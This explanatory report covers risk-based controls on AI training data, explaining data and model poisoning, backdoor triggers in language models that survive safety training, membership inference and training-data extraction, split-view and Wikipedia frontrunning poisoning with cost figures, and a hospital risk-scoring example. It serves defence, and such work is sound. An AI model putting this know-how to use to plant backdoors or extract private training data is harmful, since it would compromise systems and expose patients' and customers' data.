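# Risk-based controls on AI training data, and defences against poisoning and data inversion

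## What training-data controls protect against

Training-data controls are the checks, records and restrictions an organisation applies to the data an AI model learns from. Training adjusts the model's parameters, often billions of numbers, until its outputs fit the examples, so whatever the examples contain can shape what the model later does. The model has no written rules that an engineer could check for errors. Few organisations make all their examples themselves. They download web pages, buy datasets, collect what users type, hire people to write or label samples, and reuse the output of other models.

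Developers also cannot read all of their training data. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy of attacks from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), cites an estimate that a language model with 520 billion parameters may need 11 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) of training data.

Training-data controls protect an organisation against two threats. The first is data poisoning, in which an attacker adds or alters samples so that the trained model behaves as the attacker wants. The second is data inversion, an umbrella term for attempts to recover information about the samples from the model, or from the updates that computers exchange while training it.

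### From source to trained model

Suppose a telecommunications company trains a language model to help its support staff. It first pretrains the model on a very large general corpus, which includes a public web page on configuring a router. It then fine-tunes the model on a smaller, chosen set of data, which includes a support ticket with a customer's name, phone number and complaint.

During collection, a crawler, a program that follows links and saves what it finds, downloads the page. Whoever controls the website decides what the crawler gets, and control may have changed hands in the last year. Some public datasets list web addresses without storing copies of the pages, so an attacker may be able to buy a listed domain and put new content there, as Vassilev and colleagues explain. The ticket comes from the company's own database, but a customer typed it, so an outsider influenced that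 data too. *Development-time threats*, guidance from the software-security foundation OWASP, gives the example of fake accounts that post positive reviews so that a recommender system promotes a product more often. Attackers can also change data at the supplier, on the way to storage or in storage, and an insider is well placed to do several of these.

Text extraction turns both items into plain text. Software strips menus, scripts and layout from the page, and may also have to read a scanned attachment on the ticket. The result can differ from what a person sees, since a page can contain text that browsers do not display. Companies often use third-party software for this step, and OWASP warns that such components run inside the engineering environment, where a malicious one could reach the training data.

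Cleaning then removes duplicates, broken text and unwanted material, and should mask the customer's name and number. Contractors may check or label samples at this point, and a few deliberate mislabels look much like honest mistakes. An employee who can edit the filter rules can affect more data, because changing one line can let through a whole class of documents. Engineers next set each source's share of the training set and how many times the model will train on it, so an insider who raises one source's weight increases the influence of everything in that source.

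During pretraining, the model repeatedly predicts the next token in documents like the router page, and training adjusts its parameters to improve those predictions. Afterwards, nobody can delete the page from the model the way they could delete a row from a table. However, someone with write access to the parameters or the training code can change the model without touching the data.

The ticket enters the training data at fine-tuning, alongside sample answers from staff or contractors. A fine-tuning set is far smaller than a pretraining corpus, so one record makes up a larger share of it. Developers may gather example instructions and human feedback from many people, any of whom could submit poisoned samples. If the company had bought its base model, the supplier would have had every opportunity described so far.

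After release, the main risk is that someone extracts the customer's details from the model. Anyone who can query it can try, and anyone who holds the parameters can study it without a limit on queries. If the model keeps learning from its users, they can also alter its training data, which is how all the incidents listed by Vassilev and colleagues happened. Users corrupted Tay, a Microsoft chatbot, within 24 hours of its release on Twitter in 2016. Around the same time, attackers sent millions of emails to retrain Gmail's spam filter. The malware-scanning service VirusTotal began to misclassify a ransomware family after someone submitted similar but not identical samples through a virus-sharing platform.

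The record is short, and none of the three cases involves a poisoned pretraining corpus. The taxonomy describes poisoning as difficult to carry out in the real world because the attacker needs some control over training, but it also cites experiments in which poisoning a relatively small portion of the dataset was enough. Concern about large corpora rests on those experiments rather than on known incidents.

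### Data poisoning and model poisoning

Data poisoning takes three forms, which differ in what the attacker wants.

A degrading attack makes the model worse overall. In an early example, researchers trained a spam filter on spam that contained long runs of words from legitimate mail, and the filter began to block legitimate mail too. NIST classifies these as availability attacks because they aim to make the model unusable. Ordinary testing usually reveals them because accuracy falls.

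A targeted attack changes the model's output on a few inputs that the attacker chose in advance, such as one malicious file that a malware detector learns to classify as safe. The model works as before on all other inputs.

A backdoor is planted behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger. Gu and colleagues gave the first demonstration in 2017. They added a small patch to some training images and changed those images' labels, and the classifier then assigned any image with the patch to the class they had picked. In a language model, the trigger can be a word or phrase, and the planted behaviour can be general compliance with requests that safety training would otherwise block. The attacker needs access to the training data and, later, to the model's inputs.

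OWASP uses the example of a missile's camera system to show why testing tends to miss backdoors planted in training data. If an attacker adds pictures of ordinary houses labelled "fighter plane", a good test set may expose the fault. If the pictures show only houses with white crosses on the door, the test set will probably miss it, because testers would not think to include such houses. The attacker can then paint white crosses on the doors of real houses to make the missile mistake them for fighter planes. Checking labels can also miss poisoning, because the poisoned samples in clean-label attacks are correctly labelled, although the attacker typically needs more of them.

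Model poisoning corrupts the model itself, through tampered weights (parameters) or malicious updates. It is most common in federated learning, where participants train on their own data and send only updates to a central server, and in the supply chain, where a company downloads or buys a model from someone else. Research that Vassilev and colleagues cite found backdoors in pretrained models that survived later fine-tuning and safety training, so a buyer cannot count on training with its own clean data to remove them.

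Documents differ in how they use the terms for poisoning. OWASP has a category called "broad model poisoning" that includes data poisoning, and treats "targeted" poisoning and "backdoor" as synonyms. *Evolving Safety Landscape of Multi-Modal Large Language Models* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes a range from label flipping, which lowers overall performance, to backdoors that leave accuracy on clean inputs intact. A supplier who claims to test for "model poisoning" may mean any of several things, so a buyer should ask which.

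### What "data inversion" covers

"Data inversion" is not a standard research term. The nearest one, model inversion, has no settled meaning. *Model inversion*, a page of collected definitions, sets NIST's wording, in which the attacker obtains data similar to the training data, beside that of MITRE ATLAS, a catalogue of attacks on AI systems, in which the attacker uses confidence scores to reconstruct the training data themselves. Kew, in *How can I reduce the risks of data poisoning and data extraction?*, a practitioner's handbook entry, groups "inference/inversion attacks" under data extraction. OWASP pairs model inversion with membership inference. As an umbrella, data inversion takes in four attacks:

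- Membership inference decides whether a given record was in the training set. A simple version looks at the model's loss on the record, a measure of how badly the model predicts it. If the loss is below a threshold, such as the average for training samples, the attacker concludes that the model has seen the record. For the support ticket the answer may be harmless. For a study of patients with a rare disease, membership alone gives away a diagnosis.
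- Model inversion, in NIST's sense, reconstructs what is typical of a class. Against a face recogniser it might yield an image that resembles the photographs under one name without copying any of them. That is still a serious leak when each class is a person.
- Training-data extraction gets specific samples out of a generative model, often by supplying the beginning of a text and letting the model continue it. It depends on memorisation, a model's retention of particular samples closely enough to reproduce or detect them. The more the attacker already knows about the text, the more comes out.
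- Gradient inversion works on the updates in federated learning. A dishonest central server can manipulate the weights it sends to a participant and then compute that participant's data from the gradients, the parameter changes that come back. This happens during training, before there is a finished model to release.

Theft of the training set from a company's own servers exposes data, and so does a chatbot that discloses a document from its prompt. Neither is data inversion, which means recovering training data from what the model learned.

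### Why one control rarely answers both threats

Poisoning attacks the integrity of data before training, or between rounds of training in systems that keep learning. Inversion attacks confidentiality after training, or during it if the attacker can see gradients. A poisoned document is a bad sample that someone could in principle find and remove. Inversion can expose genuine data, such as a support ticket, which screening for malicious samples will not flag because the harm comes from the model retaining it.

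| Control | Effect on poisoning | Effect on inversion |
|---|---|---|
| Checking a file's hash (a short code computed from its contents) against the publisher's | Detects changes after publication | None |
| Withholding the model's confidence scores | None | Makes membership inference harder |
| Deleting fields the model does not need | May remove a trigger | Leaves less to recover |
| Federated learning | Adds participants who could send poisoned updates | Keeps raw data with its owners, but updates can leak it |
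| Encrypting stored data | None on samples already poisoned at the source | None on what the finished model reveals |

Some of these protections are weaker than they look. A matching hash proves that the file is the one the publisher released, but the check also passes if the publisher's copy was already poisoned. Kew recommends returning confidence scores only where users need them, but researchers have built membership inference attacks that use only the predicted label. Cryptographic methods can keep data secret throughout training, but Vassilev and colleagues point out that people who query the resulting model may still extract information about the data. Differential privacy, which mathematically limits how much one record can change what training produces, can help against both threats, though it usually reduces accuracy somewhat.

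Attackers can also combine these threats. In property inference, an attacker learns something about the dataset as a whole, such as the share of records with a sensitive attribute. Two research groups have shown that poisoning the data first can make this attack more effective.

### Measuring a control

Suppose a collection holds 10,000 documents, of which 100 are poisoned. A detector flags 80 of the poisoned documents and 198 of the 9,900 clean ones. Its recall, the share of poisoned documents it catches, is 80 per cent. Its false positive rate, the share of clean documents it wrongly flags, is 2 per cent.

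Of the 278 documents the detector flags, 198 are clean, so about 71 per cent of the documents a reviewer checks would be false alarms. That share rises as poisoned documents become rarer. With the same 100 poisoned documents among ten million clean ones, the detector would still catch 80 but would wrongly flag 200,000. Deleting everything it flags may also remove rare but valid material that the model needs.

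Recall is also a poor measure of whether the attack still works. Suppose the company removes the flagged documents, trains on the rest, and tries 200 test inputs that contain the trigger. If the planted behaviour appears on 150 of them, the attack success rate is 75 per cent, compared with perhaps 95 per cent without the detector. The detector removed four fifths of the poisoned documents, but the 20 it missed were enough to keep the backdoor working most of the time. For poisoning, the figure to ask for is the attack success rate after the control, next to the rate without it and the model's accuracy on clean inputs.

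### Three kinds of evidence

An expert recommendation is the weakest reason to trust a control. In *AI Data Security* (2025), for example, the NSA, CISA, FBI and Australian, New Zealand and British agencies recommend hashes, digital signatures and an append-only record of where data came from. They also suggest that buyers consider requiring a certificate that a dataset contains no known compromised data. Some of this advice needs no experiment to support it, since a hash that does not match shows that a file has changed. But the agencies also advise organisations to verify, "as much as possible", that a dataset is free of malicious material, and the value of that step depends entirely on how well the organisation can do it.

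Better evidence comes from a trial in which the control stopped known attacks, but the result may not hold in other settings. Activation Clustering, which groups training samples by the internal responses they produce in the model, could isolate backdoored samples in work on image classifiers. It failed when Severi and colleagues later tried it against clean-label backdoors in malware classifiers.

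The hardest test of a control is whether it withstands attackers who know about it and adapt. Vassilev and colleagues argue that researchers who propose a defence should also try to break it, because new defences often appear very powerful but soon fail against attacks their designers did not foresee. Their starkest example concerns evasion, in which attackers alter inputs to a finished model. Tramèr and colleagues tailored attacks to 13 published defences and got past all of them. Attackers have also beaten defences against poisoning in federated learning, where servers can apply rules that discard suspicious updates. They did so by optimising their updates to look normal as well as to achieve their other goals.

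A mathematical guarantee covers more attacks than any trial can test, because it applies to every attack that fits its assumptions, including those not yet invented. Many defences have no such guarantee, and measured results are hard to compare because the field lacks reliable shared benchmarks and papers tend to assume different attackers.

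## Rating data sources and uses by risk

No organisation can apply every control to every document. Risk tiering lets it decide in advance which data to check most closely. The organisation rates each data source for its intended use and assigns each combination of source and use to a tier. The tier determines which checks the data must pass, who can approve it and when to refuse it.

A risk tier applies to a data source and its use together. A crawl of the public web may be good enough for a tool that sorts feedback about the staff canteen, but too risky for one that suggests drug doses.

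### Six questions about a source and its use

*Who can write to the source?* The answer should cover everyone who could have changed the data before it arrived, including website owners, the supplier's staff and anyone who could buy a lapsed domain on a dataset's list of web addresses. The NSA, CISA and FBI estimate that buying enough lapsed domains to poison a dataset costs roughly $1,000 in many cases, and as little as $60 for one dataset.

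A data source's risk depends partly on whether anyone can verify its content. Staff can check a copied blood-test result against the laboratory's record. They can judge whether a contractor's example makes sense, though they have no original to compare it with. They can read only a small fraction of a large web crawl. The agencies consider crawls riskier than other very large datasets because they have no reference copy and no trusted curator watching for malicious edits.

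Health records and encyclopaedia articles are easy to rate for sensitivity. Combined data is harder, because many records that are harmless individually can reveal sensitive information together. The Australian Cyber Security Centre (2025) advises organisations to consider what else someone could derive from their data.

*How much can one sample influence the model?* A fine-tuning example influences the model more than a pretraining page does, because the fine-tuning set is smaller and developers pick examples they want the model to imitate.

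*What may the model do?* A bad canteen report wastes an afternoon. A bad prescription can injure someone.

The risk of someone extracting training data depends on who has access to the model. A few named testers have less opportunity to do so than the public, and people who hold the model's parameters have the most.

An organisation can turn the answers into scores. The scale here is an example. None of the official documents compared below prescribes one, and the cut-offs are a matter of judgement.

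| Question | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| W: who can write to it? | Own staff, with every change logged | Identified outsiders under contract | Anyone |
| V: can staff verify it? | Yes, against a trusted original | By expert reading only | Only a tiny fraction |
| I: how much influence does one sample have? | One of millions in pretraining | One of many thousands in fine-tuning | One of a few thousand or fewer in fine-tuning |
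| A: what could the model's actions or errors cause? | Minor inconvenience | Losses that people can reverse | Injury or irreversible loss |
| S: how sensitive is it? | Published or invented | Confidential, or ordinary personal data | Health records and similar |
| Q: who can query the model? | A few named testers | All staff, or customers with accounts | The public, or outsiders who hold the parameters |

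Two formulas combine the answers:

Poisoning score = A × (W + V + I) ÷ 3

Inversion score = S × (I + Q) ÷ 2

Both scores run from 1 to 9. A score below 4 is low, from 4 to just under 7 is medium, and 7 or more is high.

Each formula multiplies the possible harm by the attacker's opportunity, because a leak of invented text harms nobody, however easily someone can extract it. The formulas average the terms within the brackets, because strength in one area can partly make up for weakness in another. For example, an organisation can tolerate more outside writers if its staff can check every item against a trusted original. Influence appears in both formulas because a heavily weighted sample helps a poisoner and is easier for the model to memorise.

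The scores leave out how often attacks happen. The Australian guidance reports that attackers are already poisoning training data and that several organisations have been victims, but it names neither the organisations nor the methods. Without a public record of cases, any yearly probability would be a guess. The scores also only give a ranking, so a score of 8 does not mean a source is twice as dangerous as one that scores 4.

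### A hospital assistant, scored

In this hypothetical example, a hospital group wants an assistant that reads a patient's record and drafts the discharge summary, a letter telling the family doctor about the diagnosis, medicines and follow-up. A hospital doctor signs each letter. The group plans to pretrain a model on 20 million pages from an open web crawl, then fine-tune it on 200,000 clinical notes bought from a data broker and 3,000 example summaries that contractors write about invented patients. Twelve partner clinics will run their own copies of the model.

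Two of the scores, A and Q, depend only on the use, so they are the same for all three sources. The group sets A at 3 because a missing allergy could injure a patient, and a busy doctor might sign the draft without noticing. Q is also 3, because the clinics will hold the parameters.

| Source | W | V | I | A | Poisoning | S | Q | Inversion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open web crawl | 3 | 3 | 1 | 3 | 7.0, high | 1 | 3 | 2.0, low |
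| Purchased notes | 2 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 6.0, medium | 3 | 3 | 7.5, high |
| Contractors' examples | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 7.0, high | 1 | 3 | 3.0, low |

The web crawl and the contractors' examples get the same poisoning score for different reasons. Anyone can write a web page and nobody can read 20 million of them, but each page is a tiny part of the corpus. The contractors are known and their work is short enough to read in full, but each example is one three-thousandth of its set, which is more than 6,000 times a single web page's share of the crawl.

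The results also show why the two threats need separate ratings. Averaging each source's two scores would give 4.5, 6.75 and 5, putting all three sources in the medium tier. Using the higher score would put all three in the high tier. Either method would treat the sources alike, although the notes mainly need protection against leaks and the other two mainly need a search for planted text.

A single score can also hide a trade-off. For sensitive content, the Australian guidance suggests generating synthetic data that keeps the important features of the real data, but it also advises organisations to prefer real data because generation can introduce bias. If the hospital replaced the purchased notes with synthetic ones, its inversion score would fall. But the tool that generated them would then be writing to the source, so the group would have to rate that tool for poisoning.

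The group then sets these conditions:

| Source | Required checks | Approver | Refuse the data if |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open web crawl | Hold it on an isolated system; compare hashes where the publisher supplies them; keep treatment advice only if several independent sites agree; screen for planted text; mask obvious personal details | Clinical safety lead and head of security | The group lacks the staff or tools to screen it, or nobody can say when and how the crawl took place |
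| Purchased notes | Obtain a signed delivery and a record of origin; have clinicians read a random sample; remove identifying details and duplicates; try to extract notes from the finished model before release | Data protection officer and head of security | The broker cannot show a right to sell the notes for training, or reviewers still find identifiable patients after masking |
| Contractors' examples | Confirm each writer's identity; log every example under its writer's name; have a second clinician read all of them; cap each writer's share; confirm that the patients are invented | Clinical safety lead and head of security | The log does not show who wrote an example, or a writer cannot explain an unusual instruction or repeated phrase |

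Several of these checks follow the official guidance. The Australian agency recommends storing outside data on dedicated, isolated systems and moving it only after testing it for malicious content. The test of agreement between sites comes from the NSA, CISA and the FBI. For example, they suggest accepting an image and its caption only when the pair appears on many websites. They prefer this to a list of trusted domains, which they call "ad-hoc and insufficient". The first condition for refusal also comes from these three agencies, which advise organisations without the resources for due diligence not to use web-crawled data until some form of trust infrastructure exists.

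For the contractors' examples, the group could also train several trial models, each without one writer's work, and compare their behaviour. The Australian guidance describes a similar method, which compares models trained on different datasets or subsets, but warns that the cost may be impractical in lower-risk situations. That is a good reason to keep the method for the high tier.

None of the approvers should belong to the team that wants the data, since that team has a motive to score it low. The approvers also need to know which assumptions the scores depend on. If a contractor saves time by copying a real patient's details, S for that source rises from 1 to 3 and its inversion score rises from 3 to 9, the maximum. If the group keeps the parameters to itself and lets only hospital staff use the assistant, Q drops to 2 and the inversion score for the purchased notes falls to 6, which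 would move them from high to medium without any change to the data.

Ratings go out of date as the data or the use changes. NSA, CISA and FBI call for fresh verification whenever new data or user feedback enters the model. A new use needs a new rating too. For the canteen tool, A would be 1 and the same web crawl would have a poisoning score of only 2.3. If another team later built a clinical assistant on the canteen model, it would inherit data that had passed only low-tier checks. The first team should therefore pass on its ratings with the model, so that the second team knows what it has to redo.

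### What official documents ask for

The agencies' guidance of May 2025 groups data security risks into three areas: the data supply chain, maliciously modified data, and data drift. Drift occurs when a model's inputs gradually stop resembling its training data, so its accuracy declines without any attack. The guidance suggests that slow changes in performance indicate drift and abrupt ones indicate an attack. That rule does not help much with backdoors, which cause no visible change until someone uses the trigger.

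Its ten steps are mostly familiar security practice. Three deal with tampering by using reliable sources and recording provenance, checking hashes, and signing revisions digitally. Four protect the stored data through classification with access controls, encryption, certified storage and secure deletion. The others are trusted computing infrastructure, privacy-preserving techniques and continuing risk assessment. Only the privacy techniques, which include masking and differential privacy, limit what a finished model can reveal about its training data. None of the ten steps includes searching the content for planted samples, although the later pages on specific risks recommend it.

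The guidance asks organisations to classify data by sensitivity, which covers only part of an inversion rating and none of a poisoning rating. It also says that a system's output should generally have the same classification as its input, which would mean the hospital treating every draft as a patient record. The guidance doesn't list inversion separately among its three risks. It discusses inversion under maliciously modified data, even though someone who extracts a patient's details hasn't modified any data. An organisation that copied the three headings into its risk register could easily end up with nobody responsible for inversion.

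The Australian guidance separates the two more clearly, with one entry for data poisoning and another for training data exposure. Each entry has its own question for suppliers and is linked to attack codes in the NIST taxonomy by Vassilev and colleagues. Five codes are listed for poisoning and six for exposure, with none in common. Organisations use their own risk assessments to decide which measures to prioritise. They can use the taxonomy as a shared vocabulary for those assessments, but it does not assign tiers.

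NIST is also developing control overlays, which are closer to a checklist. Each overlay selects and adapts controls for a particular kind of system from Special Publication 800-53, NIST's large catalogue of security and privacy controls. NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems* (2025) proposes five overlays, including one for organisations that adapt a language model and one for AI developers. Buyers may know the project by its earlier name, Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems, which NIST changed in October 2026 after an executive order told US agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence".

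The overlays are behind schedule. NIST had aimed to issue a first public draft early in the US fiscal year 2026, which began in October 2025. In January 2026 it instead released an annotated outline for predictive AI, labelled a discussion draft (NIST, 2026). The project page still listed that outline as the latest draft in October 2026. The hospital's assistant generates text, so the outline does not cover it.

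The EU AI Act is the only law in this comparison, and it bases duties on how a system is used. Articles 10 and 15 apply to systems the Act classes as high-risk. Article 10 sets quality criteria for training, validation and testing data, including how developers collected and prepared it and whether it could cause bias. Article 15 covers accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. It calls for measures, where appropriate, against data poisoning, model poisoning and attacks on confidentiality, which include data inversion, but it leaves the choice of controls to the developer.

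Neither article applies yet. High-risk duties were due to start on 2 August 2026, but technical standards and national authorities were not ready. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), often called the AI Omnibus, moved the start to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as recruitment and credit assessment, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products already covered by EU safety law, such as medical devices.

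The later date would most likely apply to the discharge assistant, if it is high-risk at all. Whether it is high-risk depends on whether it counts as a medical device, or as a safety component of one, and whether the device needs an outside assessment. Under the amended Act, AI used solely for convenience, automation or user assistance is not a safety component, but a system whose failure would endanger health is one. A supplier might call the assistant a typing aid, but the group would find it hard to agree, because it gave A a 3 on the grounds that a bad draft could injure a patient.

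Other details could change what the hospital has to do, and when:

- By August 2027, the European Commission must specify where product law already gives equal protection. It can then limit the Act's requirements for those products, including Articles 10 and 15.
- Systems already on the market before the duties start are exempt until their design changes significantly. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.
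- A new Article 4a lets developers use sensitive personal data to detect and correct bias, if other data will not do. They must restrict access and delete the data afterwards. A hospital that adds patients' ethnicity for this purpose has created another source, which needs its own inversion rating.

| Document | Treats poisoning and inversion separately? | How it sets priorities | Status in December 2026 |
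|---|---|---|---|
| NSA, CISA and FBI guidance | Only in part | By sensitivity of the data | Voluntary; published 22 May 2025 |
| Australian Cyber Security Centre guidance | Yes | By each organisation's own assessment | Voluntary; published 16 October 2025, updated 5 March 2026 |
| NIST taxonomy | Yes | It does not | Published reference; creates no duties |
| NIST overlays | No draft for generative AI yet | By type of system | In development; January 2026 outline was still the latest draft listed on 20 October |
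| EU AI Act, Articles 10 and 15 | Article 15 names both kinds of attack | By use | Law, but these duties start in December 2027 or August 2028 |

In its announcement of the May 2025 guidance, NSA (2025) encourages adoption and describes the guidance as especially relevant to defence bodies and their contractors. A hospital can use parts of it, but following it would not show that the hospital meets the EU's requirements.

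### What the recommendations leave out

The documents compared here are a small sample of the available advice. *Mapping AI Risk Mitigations* (Saeri, Lloyd George and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 13 frameworks published between 2023 and 2025 and extracted 831 separate measures for reducing AI risk. It placed 57 of these (7 per cent) under data governance, compared with 127 under testing and auditing and 125 under risk management.

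All 57 measures came from seven of the frameworks, and the other six had none in that category. The category covers legal compliance, data quality, user privacy and the removal of harmful content, so the total is not a count of defences against poisoning or inversion. Some relevant measures may also appear under model security or testing. Saeri and colleagues warn that how often a measure appears does not necessarily reflect its importance.

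They did not assess the effectiveness, cost or interactions of the 831 measures, and many of the measures do not specify which risk they address. This is a serious gap for anyone who sets tiers, because a tier is only as useful as its checks. An organisation could copy dozens of recommendations into its high tier and still not know whether they lower the attack success rate. It should at least write down which threat each check addresses and what result would count as a failure.

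### The case for tiering and its weak point

The main argument for tiering is that expert attention is scarce. A clinician could read the contractors' 3,000 examples in 300 hours, at six minutes each, but spending one minute on each of the 20 million web pages would take more than 330,000 hours. A rule requiring the same review for every source would either be impossible to follow or leave the examples largely unread. Tiering lets the hospital read the examples in full, use software on the web pages and spend its privacy budget on the notes.

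The weak point is that all the sources end up in the same model. Suppose the group also adds its own patient leaflets to the pretraining data. Its staff write them, log every change and can check the text against approved originals, so W, V and I are all 1. The poisoning score is 3, which is low even though A is 3. But an employee who can edit both the leaflets and their originals could still plant a backdoor, if a few samples are enough. An attacker who knows the tiers also has a reason to choose the source with the fewest checks.

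How much this matters depends on whether a larger corpus dilutes poison. The formula is based on the assumption that it does, so a web page gets a lower influence score than a fine-tuning example. That assumption is wrong if the number of poisoned samples matters more than their share. Dropping I and averaging only W and V would raise the web crawl's poisoning score from 7 to 9 and lower the score of the contractors' examples from 7 to 6. An organisation that relies on dilution could therefore assign its reviewers to the wrong source.

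Tiering is therefore a good way to ration human review, but every source, including the leaflets, should still go through hash comparison, logging and basic screening, which are automated and take little effort to run. Higher tiers should add to those checks. Tests of the finished model should depend on the harm it could do, even if all its sources had low scores.

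## Acquiring data from the web, suppliers, contributors and other models

An organisation has the most control over outside data before accepting it, when it can still refuse a source, ask for better records or take less data. Once a model has been trained on the data, retraining the model without it may be the only sure way to remove its influence.

The *Data Provenance and Source Vetting* control from FINOS, a foundation for open-source software in finance, requires firms to explicitly approve each data source and document its provenance before using the data for training or letting a chatbot search it while answering. Firms may not use data from unvetted sources in production. The control does not specify what vetting involves, so each firm has to design its own procedure.

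### Seven steps at intake

The hospital group that wants a discharge-summary assistant could take its web crawl, purchased notes and contractors' examples through the same steps:

1. Identify the source. The group names whoever controls the data now and traces resold data back to whoever first recorded it. For the purchased notes, that means the clinics whose doctors wrote them as well as the broker. It also lists the software that fetches the data, since a downloader can alter what it saves.
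2. Establish rights and permitted use. A licence for research may not cover a commercial product, and permission to train a model may not extend to giving twelve clinics its parameters. The group also looks for refusals, such as a notice that a website's owner does not allow AI training.
3. Obtain a provenance record. The group asks for the record before the data, so that it can turn down a poor one without ever having held anyone's medical notes.
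4. Verify integrity. Staff compare hashes and signatures with values that the supplier sent by a separate route. If the hash sits on the same server as the file, an intruder can replace both.
5. Hold the data in quarantine. The files go into isolated storage that no training job can read. Some file types are dangerous merely to open. The Coalition for Secure AI's *Establish Risks and Controls for the AI Supply Chain* (2025) gives the example of Python's pickle format, which can run hidden code when a program loads the file.
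6. Take a fixed snapshot. Staff make a read-only copy, hash it and give it a version number. The US Air Force is creating a "golden record" of training data for a similar purpose, according to GovCIO Media's *Air Force, Coast Guard Talk Data Security Efforts for AI Development*.
7. Approve or refuse. Reviewers screen the snapshot, and the approvers for its risk tier decide. They record refusals too, so that another team does not bring in the same data for a different project.

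The snapshot comes before the screening because a live source can change after staff check it. If staff checked the web pages on Monday and the training job downloaded them again on Friday, the model would learn from copies that nobody had checked.

### What a provenance record should contain

The Coalition for Secure AI, an industry group, recommends a manifest that lists source versions, points of origin, hashes, token counts and preprocessing steps for training, validation and fine-tuning data. The table adds fields for rights, collection, contributors and any models that generated the data, because an investigator would need them to work out what else to withdraw.

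| Field | What to record | What it helps to answer later |
|---|---|---|
| Source and version | Name, publisher, exact release or crawl date | Which release did the model learn from? |
| Origin | Web addresses, repository or broker, and everyone who handled the data on the way | Who could have changed it? |
| Rights | Licence, consent, permitted uses, expiry date | May a new project use it? |
| Collection | Dates, method, software and settings | Could the content have changed before download? |
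| Hashes | One per file, with the date and the name of whoever computed it | Is this the same copy? |
| Contents | Numbers of records and tokens, languages, known personal data | Has anything appeared or disappeared? |
| Contributors | A code for each writer or labeller | What else did this person supply? |
| Generating model | Name, version, base model, instructions | Could the model have passed on a trait? |
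| Changes so far | Every cleaning or filtering step, with its settings | What did someone remove or rewrite? |

No single standard covers all of these fields. Croissant, a format for dataset metadata, comes closest. *Croissant* (2024) explains that the format builds on Schema.org, a vocabulary for describing datasets and other web content. A Croissant file gives the dataset's name, licence and creators, lists its files, describes the structure of its records and marks which parts are for training or testing. It can also show whether the dataset is a fixed snapshot or live. *A Standardized Machine-readable Dataset Documentation Format for Responsible AI* (2024) describes related documentation for responsible AI.

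Hospitals have had trouble producing such files because they are often not allowed to upload their data to a service that would write the metadata. *Croissant Baker* (2026) presents a tool for this situation. The tool includes responsible-AI details only if the user supplies them, so a valid file can still lack the facts a reviewer most needs, such as how the records were collected.

Software makers use a bill of materials to list the components of a program, and the two main formats, SPDX and CycloneDX, now have entries for models and datasets. The hospital could use one to connect each dataset version to every model trained on it, so that staff could quickly find the affected models if the broker later withdrew the notes. A bill of materials usually contains little about individual records.

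Signed content credentials, most often in the C2PA format, are attached to a single image, video or document and let the recipient check who signed the item's history and whether the item has changed since. Periop Leader (2025) reports that joint guidance from NSA and its partners recommends using credentials to verify the origin and edit history of training material. Credentials suit valuable individual items better than crawled data, because most web pages have none and software that resizes or converts a picture often discards them.

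In all three formats, a record can be false even if the supplier has filled in every field and signed it.

### When web content changes after someone lists it

Many public image datasets are lists of web addresses with a caption for each picture. Storage costs, privacy and copyright discourage maintainers from distributing the pictures, so each user downloads them from the listed addresses. In *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) showed how an attacker could exploit the delay between the listing of a picture and its download. In what they call split-view poisoning, a user receives a different picture from the one the maintainer saw at the same address, typically because the domain has lapsed and someone else has bought it.

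Researchers looked for lapsed domains in ten datasets in 2022 and priced them in July 2023. For $60, an attacker could have bought control of 0.01 per cent of the images in LAION-400M or COYO-700M. For $1,000, an attacker could have controlled at least 0.05 per cent of LAION-400M, released in 2021, and at least 0.61 per cent of FaceScrub, a 2014 collection of faces. Older datasets tended to be more exposed because more of their domains had lapsed, but COYO-700M was vulnerable on the day of its release. Its makers had spent nearly a year collecting it, and by then an attacker could have bought domains hosting 0.1 per cent of its images for under $1,000 in total.

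The attack would fail if everyone used old copies of the datasets, so the researchers bought six lapsed domains from each dataset and logged the requests, returning an error message instead of a picture. Over six months they counted more than 800 downloads that an attacker could have poisoned.

They also tested the effect of such an attack on a model by replacing pictures in their own copy of LAION-400M. For each of ten target images, they changed 1,000 pictures, or 0.00025 per cent of the dataset, and left the captions alone. The trained model misclassified 60 per cent of the targets as the class the researchers had chosen. A second set of changes, meant to make a safety filter treat harmless pictures as obscene, worked for 90 per cent of the targets. These percentages are rough because each test had only ten targets and the model was trained only once. They are still evidence against relying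 on a dataset's size to dilute poisoned data, since altering one picture in 400,000 was enough to cause an error.

Carlini and colleagues found no sign that anyone had carried out the attack. They searched two datasets for domains that had changed both owner and pictures. The one suspicious domain belonged to a domain trader who was serving advertisements.

Wikipedia is vulnerable to a different attack, frontrunning poisoning, in which someone makes a malicious edit just before a page is archived. Wikipedia forbids crawling of the live site and offers regular snapshots instead, which many language models are trained on. At the time of the study, its software archived the English edition twice a month, going through the articles in a fixed order over nearly a day. Volunteers revert most vandalism within minutes, but if the software archives the page first, the edit stays in that snapshot permanently.

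The researchers could usually predict when a page would be archived to within about half an hour, and about a third of reversions took longer than an hour. From this they estimated that an attacker could get malicious edits into 6.5 per cent of English articles. Of 35 other language editions, 22 were easier to poison, with estimates as high as 25.3 per cent. They made no edits themselves, and they expected rate limits and bans to keep a real attack well below these levels.

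### What hashes and slower snapshots fix

A dataset's maintainer can prevent split-view poisoning by publishing a cryptographic hash of every picture. Users then discard any download whose hash does not match. The hash has to cover the picture itself. LAION once released hashes of its URLs and captions, which would still match if the picture at a URL had changed.

Rejecting every picture whose hash has changed throws away a lot of good data. Carlini and colleagues had an original copy of the CC3M dataset from 2018 and downloaded the pictures again from the same addresses in 2023. Of 3.3 million pictures, 2.9 million were still online, but only 1.1 million matched their original hashes. The hash changes when a website resizes or recompresses a picture, so most of the other 1.8 million changes were probably harmless. A perceptual hash, which tolerates small changes, would keep more of these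 pictures, but an attacker can design a poisoned picture to pass that looser test.

Maintainers have adopted hashes only in part:

- Six datasets, including CC3M and LAION-400M, began to supply hashes of their pictures after the researchers contacted them.
- The researchers added an optional check to img2dataset, the downloader behind about three quarters of the requests to their domains.
- Three datasets that came out after the first version of the paper, including Falcon RefinedWeb, still had no hashes when the researchers updated their table.
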